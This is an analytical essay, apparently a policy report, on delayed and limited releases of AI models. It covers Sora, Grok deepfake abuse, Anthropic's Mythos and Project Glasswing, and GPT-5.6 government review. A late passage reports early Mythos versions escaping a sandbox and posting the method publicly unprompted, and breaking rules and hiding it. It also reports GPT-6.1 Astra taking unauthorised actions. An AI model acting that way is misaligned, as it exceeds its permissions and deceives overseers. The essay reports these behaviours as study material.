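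| Wan 2.1 (open weights) | About a day | Kept later main versions closed, for commercial reasons | Every downloaded copy and adapter |

Alibaba stopped publishing its main Wan models in September 2025. Cui and colleagues studied forum posts from at least four months later, and Wan still dominated the videos. Even a complete change of policy did not make the older models less useful for abuse.

Hosted access lets a company correct mistakes, but only if it chooses to. In late December 2025, users of xAI's hosted model Grok began using its image-editing feature to sexualise pictures of people without their consent, producing up to 7,751 images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is more than 100 times the number of items they found on 4chan in 41 days, although "sexualised" is a looser category than the one they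 used there. People who would never install a video model can use a button in a popular app, and xAI had deliberately built its image and video service to allow sexual content.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in the same year as Stable Diffusion, but with filtered training data and checks on both prompts and generated images. Researchers got it to produce some forbidden images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. The filters and OpenAI's willingness to suspend users probably did more to prevent abuse than admitting users gradually from a waiting list, since no comparable wave of abuse followed when the waiting list ended.

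### What Sora's ten months bought

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and released it in December, using part of the delay to prepare the model for the public. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that more than 300 artists and other early users from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. Outside testers in nine countries tried to produce forbidden videos. Some had worked with a version without safeguards early in the year. From September, they tested the actual product and examined more than 15,000 results. They found gaps in the filters for uploaded and edited material, which OpenAI closed before launch.

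The public version was for adults only, and just a small pilot group could upload pictures of people. OpenAI scanned uploads for known images of child abuse. In a test with about 200 prompts for nudity and suggestive content, the filters stopped 97.6 per cent, so about five got through. Separate software for recognising children in uploaded pictures missed 34 of 1,589 realistic examples.

The delay also led OpenAI to weaken one safeguard. Artists complained that a visible watermark interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. Those videos carried only a hidden record of their origin.

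These are real improvements, but they don't clearly explain a ten-month wait. Testing the actual product took only about three months, and the rest of the wait may have had more to do with Sora's speed and cost.

It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI published test scores but did not report how often early users tried to misuse Sora or how often the public succeeded after launch. For GPT-2, it had at least reported what it saw on public forums. The best available guess comes from comparing Sora with the other tools people could use. Between February and early June 2024, Sora was well ahead of any video generator open to the public, so withholding it may have prevented some convincing fakes. By July, Kling, Dream Machine and Gen-3 Alpha were all open, so anyone who wanted a fake video for the American presidential election in November had several tools to choose from.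 Withholding Sora then protected voters only to the extent that those tools were less capable or had stronger safeguards.

When OpenAI launched Sora, it said it was doing so "now to give society time to explore its possibilities" and develop norms for its use. The same reasoning would have supported a limited public launch in February.

Some of the preparation had lasting value. OpenAI opened Sora 2 to users without any wait, and according to its system card, its safeguards built on lessons from the first Sora. By then OpenAI had experience from the artists, the testers and nearly ten months of public use. A company that has done this work once may not need another long delay for its next model, unless that model's abilities create a different kind of danger.

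### Who does the testing

Supporters of quick release can fairly reply that 300 artists and a team of testers won't behave like the public. The artists wanted to make films and had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. No private trial would have produced a market in watermark removers, and a few hundred people can't show how a violent clip will spread on TikTok. If a company can learn these things only from public use, a longer private trial mostly delays learning them.

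Unlike the artists and testers, the people in the 4chan videos did not agree to take part, and most had no way of knowing that somebody had used their picture. If a company improves its filters in response, the change may help other people later, but it doesn't help them. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, quotes Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. He was angry that changes seemed to happen for business reasons and not because of the harm. He said Sora had got people used to doubting what they saw, and "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

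Public use also reveals some harms more readily than others. The studios found copies of their characters within a day, had lawyers ready and got ByteDance to change its product within weeks. A student whose classmate has made a sexual video of her may never find out, and if she does, she probably can't get a meeting with the company. Developers who rely on complaints to find problems will tend to fix copyright problems first.

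The argument for releasing a model early to learn from public use is strongest when a fault is hard to predict and mainly affects people who chose to use the product. Sexual images of real people are a predictable problem, and they mainly harm people who made no such choice. Anyone who had followed Stable Diffusion since 2022 could have predicted that people would use an open video model with few safeguards to make this kind of content.

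A company could compromise by delaying one feature instead of the whole model, as OpenAI did when it limited uploads to Sora. When each version launched, most users could generate scenes from text but couldn't animate a photograph of somebody else. Outside developers and artists lost fairly little, and people who had never signed up for Sora got some protection while OpenAI worked on its filters. A company that publishes weights has a cruder option. It can publish a text-to-video model and hold back the one that animates photographs, although people could still train an adapter on someone's pictures.

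## Who uses the model during the delay

When OpenAI limited uploads to Sora, a small pilot group could still animate photographs of people. A delayed model nearly always has some users, and most of them belong to one of four groups.

| Group | What they gain | What outsiders lose meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Faster work, including on the next model | Ground to the developer, if they compete with it |
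| Chosen partners | Time to repair their own products | Equal terms with any partner they compete with |
| Government reviewers | Early knowledge of dangerous abilities, and sometimes a say in who gets the model | A release date they can plan around |
| Early testers | Free use and some influence on the product | The chance to check the developer's claims themselves |

Independent developers and researchers are usually in none of these groups. Their loss of access may be justified if the people who have the model use the delay to protect everyone else. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, is the best case for judging this.

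### Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that signs of the model's ability during training had worried the company, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before widespread internal use, in case the model damaged Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, 42 days later, and published the 244-page system card the same day. It had decided not to offer the model to the public, largely because Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld as a general precaution because it didn't know what effects it would have. Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and could name the organisations best placed to reduce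 it.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic thought its overall research sped up much less, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain raises the pace by about 30 per cent. The public first got a model of this level 105 days after the staff did, so on these figures the staff gained about a month of extra progress. The lead this gave them over rival laboratories was smaller, because rivals had AI tools too.

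Most outside researchers could read about Mythos but couldn't test it. Anthropic gave it to several external groups, including government organisations, METR and the research group Epoch AI. One evaluation found that Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though it failed to break into a simulated industrial system. Such results are more convincing than a company's own tests, but Anthropic still chose the testers. Anthropic also concluded from staff interviews that human research, not help from earlier AI models, explained Mythos's unusually large improvement. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least back up in public.

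### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos with outside organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, but Anthropic monitored their requests without blocking any, to avoid interfering with legitimate work.

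Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to help volunteers deal with the flaws the model found. That split looks poor in hindsight, because finding the flaws turned out to be easier than dealing with them.

Early on, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine. The people who maintain the software had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

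In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed. The clearest evidence of repairs came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model. Some of the difference may be because Mozilla searched harder the second time.

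On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The programme then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number.

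### What open-source maintainers got

The Linux Foundation was a partner in the programme, and individual open-source maintainers could apply for access through another Anthropic scheme. Most affected maintainers, however, received reports about their software rather than access to the model. Anthropic ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, hired outside security firms to check the results and reported the confirmed flaws to the maintainers.

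Anthropic tracks these reports on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted it soon after it opened in May. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by its other models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
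| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the remaining reports even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate somewhat overstates the problem, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws nobody intends to fix, and Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make quietly. But a patch protects people only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have.

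Checking was also slow. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 checked reports had reached maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to write fixes.

In October, Anthropic launched a free service that scans a project when its maintainers ask. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) explains that the service sends proposed fixes along with the findings. This is an improvement on a bare list of faults, but maintainers still have to decide which reports matter and whether a proposed fix breaks something else.

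Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data, has written about the reports he received at both stages. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported in May that Mythos had found one security flaw. In November he had 45 reports from the new scanner. Of the 34 that were public by then, he had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor security flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. In his later post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he wrote that 41 of the 45 reports did identify some kind of problem, though most were trivial and involved faults no user had run into. He was considering whether to leave the programme if the reports didn't improve.

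### Marketing and favouritism

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has suspected since the launch that Glasswing was overhyped marketing. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. He also found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the work of sorting good reports from bad was "shifting onto the open source maintainers Glasswing promised to help".

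Some of this criticism is unfair. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Garrity's figures against the dashboard and pointed out that the dashboard counts 629 patches because it includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also fix their own products quietly, so outsiders can't count most of what the programme achieved. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest because it sells data on security flaws. The low number of attacks proves little either way. Attacks may be rare because defenders fixed the flaws first, or because the flaws were never useful to attackers.

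The criticism of Anthropic's ratings is harder to answer. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Without an independent check, a headline figure of thousands of serious flaws is therefore likely to be much too high.

Outsiders also had to take a lot on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, because publishing an unfixed flaw shows attackers how to use it. As a partial solution, it publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed.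 This proves that Anthropic had the finding when it said it did, but not that the flaw was serious.

The complaint that the programme favours large firms is partly an objection to its purpose. A flaw in Windows or an iPhone affects so many people that giving Microsoft and Apple the model first probably protects more of the public than giving it to 50 startups. But the partners also gained commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors did not have access to Mythos. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Willison, who works independently, welcomed the money for security but called the lack of a general release bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

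Anthropic's own figures suggest that security teams with the authority to change their software could do a lot without access to the best model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anybody could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept a patch, so comparing their results with those from the invitation-only model overstates how useful Opus 4.7 was.

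### How long the head start lasted

The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. By then, Anthropic had trained a new model, which it released in two configurations, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for everyone (Anthropic, 2026). A US order soon interrupted access to both, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

Fable 5 gave outsiders less than the partners had. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and that a broad range of biology questions went to an older model. Anthropic also restricted advanced machine-learning work that might help its rivals. An independent researcher in either field could pay for Fable 5 and still be unable to use it for their most important work.

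The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a service that Anthropic offered businesses in August. Mythos 5 scans a customer's code, and the customer sees the results without using the model directly. This suits a company that wants to fix its own code but is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know how the model works or where it fails. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals could apply for three levels of access.

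Other developers had begun to catch up. Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after the Mythos announcement. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September and was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

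An organisation like Mozilla could make hundreds of repairs to a product it controlled in four or five months. Open-source maintainers needed longer. By November, when most of the head start was over, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A longer delay might have helped, but only if Anthropic or somebody else had paid more people to check reports and write fixes.

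### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the US government approved the first customers.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Agencies had not yet built the framework when GPT-5.6 was ready, but the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy still asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

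OpenAI began a preview on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or types, so an outside developer couldn't tell whether a competitor had the model or how to qualify for access. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

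Axios reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Unlike partners, government reviewers can compare models from competing companies and may know about threats that no company has seen. They also have no product to sell, but Dean Ball warned that some parts of government have an interest in keeping software flaws for their own use.

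OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The limit had lasted 13 days, but OpenAI might have waited for some of that time anyway, because Fortune (2026) reported at the start of the preview that it planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. OpenAI said the most powerful version had not reached the "Critical" level. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, that version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

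A single 13-day wait does a small software company little harm, but repeated waits would do more. If OpenAI released a new model every two months and the same 20 companies always got it 13 days early, their competitors would be one model behind for about a fifth of the year. This is a good reason to publish the criteria for early access, even if the companies' names have to stay secret for a time. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the voluntary system had become a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

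### When the model itself is the problem

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group first. It started with businesses so that they could fix security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done things that nobody had authorised.

Partners are much less useful when the problem is a model that ignores its instructions. Mozilla can repair Firefox before hackers get a better tool, but it can't repair the model. The model's developer has to find the cause and retrain the model or add stronger controls, and its own staff usually notice the problem. Each new partner also gives the model more computers on which it can misbehave.

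Anthropic had seen something similar with early versions of Mythos. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model got out and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic reported no clear case of such concealment in the final version. But some outside pilot users had received the earlier versions, so limiting access did not confine the risk entirely to the company.

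A delay of this kind can hurt independent developers less than it seems to, because a model that exceeds its permissions is a poor foundation for a product. Safety researchers lose more, since the faulty version is the one they would most like to study. A company could let a few of them examine that version on an isolated system, which would be a better use of limited access than adding more business customers. By November, outside developers were using a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

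### The Sora testers' protest

Early testers have less power than partners or governments, and sometimes resent the arrangement. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with the model. OpenAI closed the whole early-access programme about three hours later. The company could end the unauthorised access that day because Sora ran on its own servers, but Meta could not do the same after the LLaMA leak.

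In an open letter, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing Sora and giving feedback without pay for a company worth about $150 billion. OpenAI would hold a competition to choose a few of them to have their films screened. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to share anything they made. The artists thought the programme served publicity more than art and called themselves "PR puppets". They said they were not against AI as an artistic tool, and encouraged others to use open-source video generators. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback.

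The complaint about pay has some merit. Early testers made an average of about 1,650 requests each. If each request took two minutes, that is about 55 hours per tester. But testers got free use of a tool that nobody else could buy, and they could stop whenever they liked.

The approval rule matters more to everyone outside the programme. The public saw only clips OpenAI had approved, so hundreds of testers added very little to what outsiders could learn about Sora's faults. OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 had been in a better position because their results became public, including the unwelcome ones. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its early testers should let those testers publish criticism without approval, after a short wait if they find something dangerous.

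Limited access works best when the developer knows in advance who should have the model. The maker of a browser should get a hacking model early, and a specialist in biological weapons should test a model that might help to build them. If these partners have enough staff, they can do the work as well as the public could, and with less risk. But a developer can't choose partners this way to find new uses or unexpected faults, because it doesn't yet know who the right people are. After Mythos found a single flaw in curl, a community effort found 18 more, one of which had been there for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. All 18 were of low or medium severity, but a scan with the best model available had missed them.
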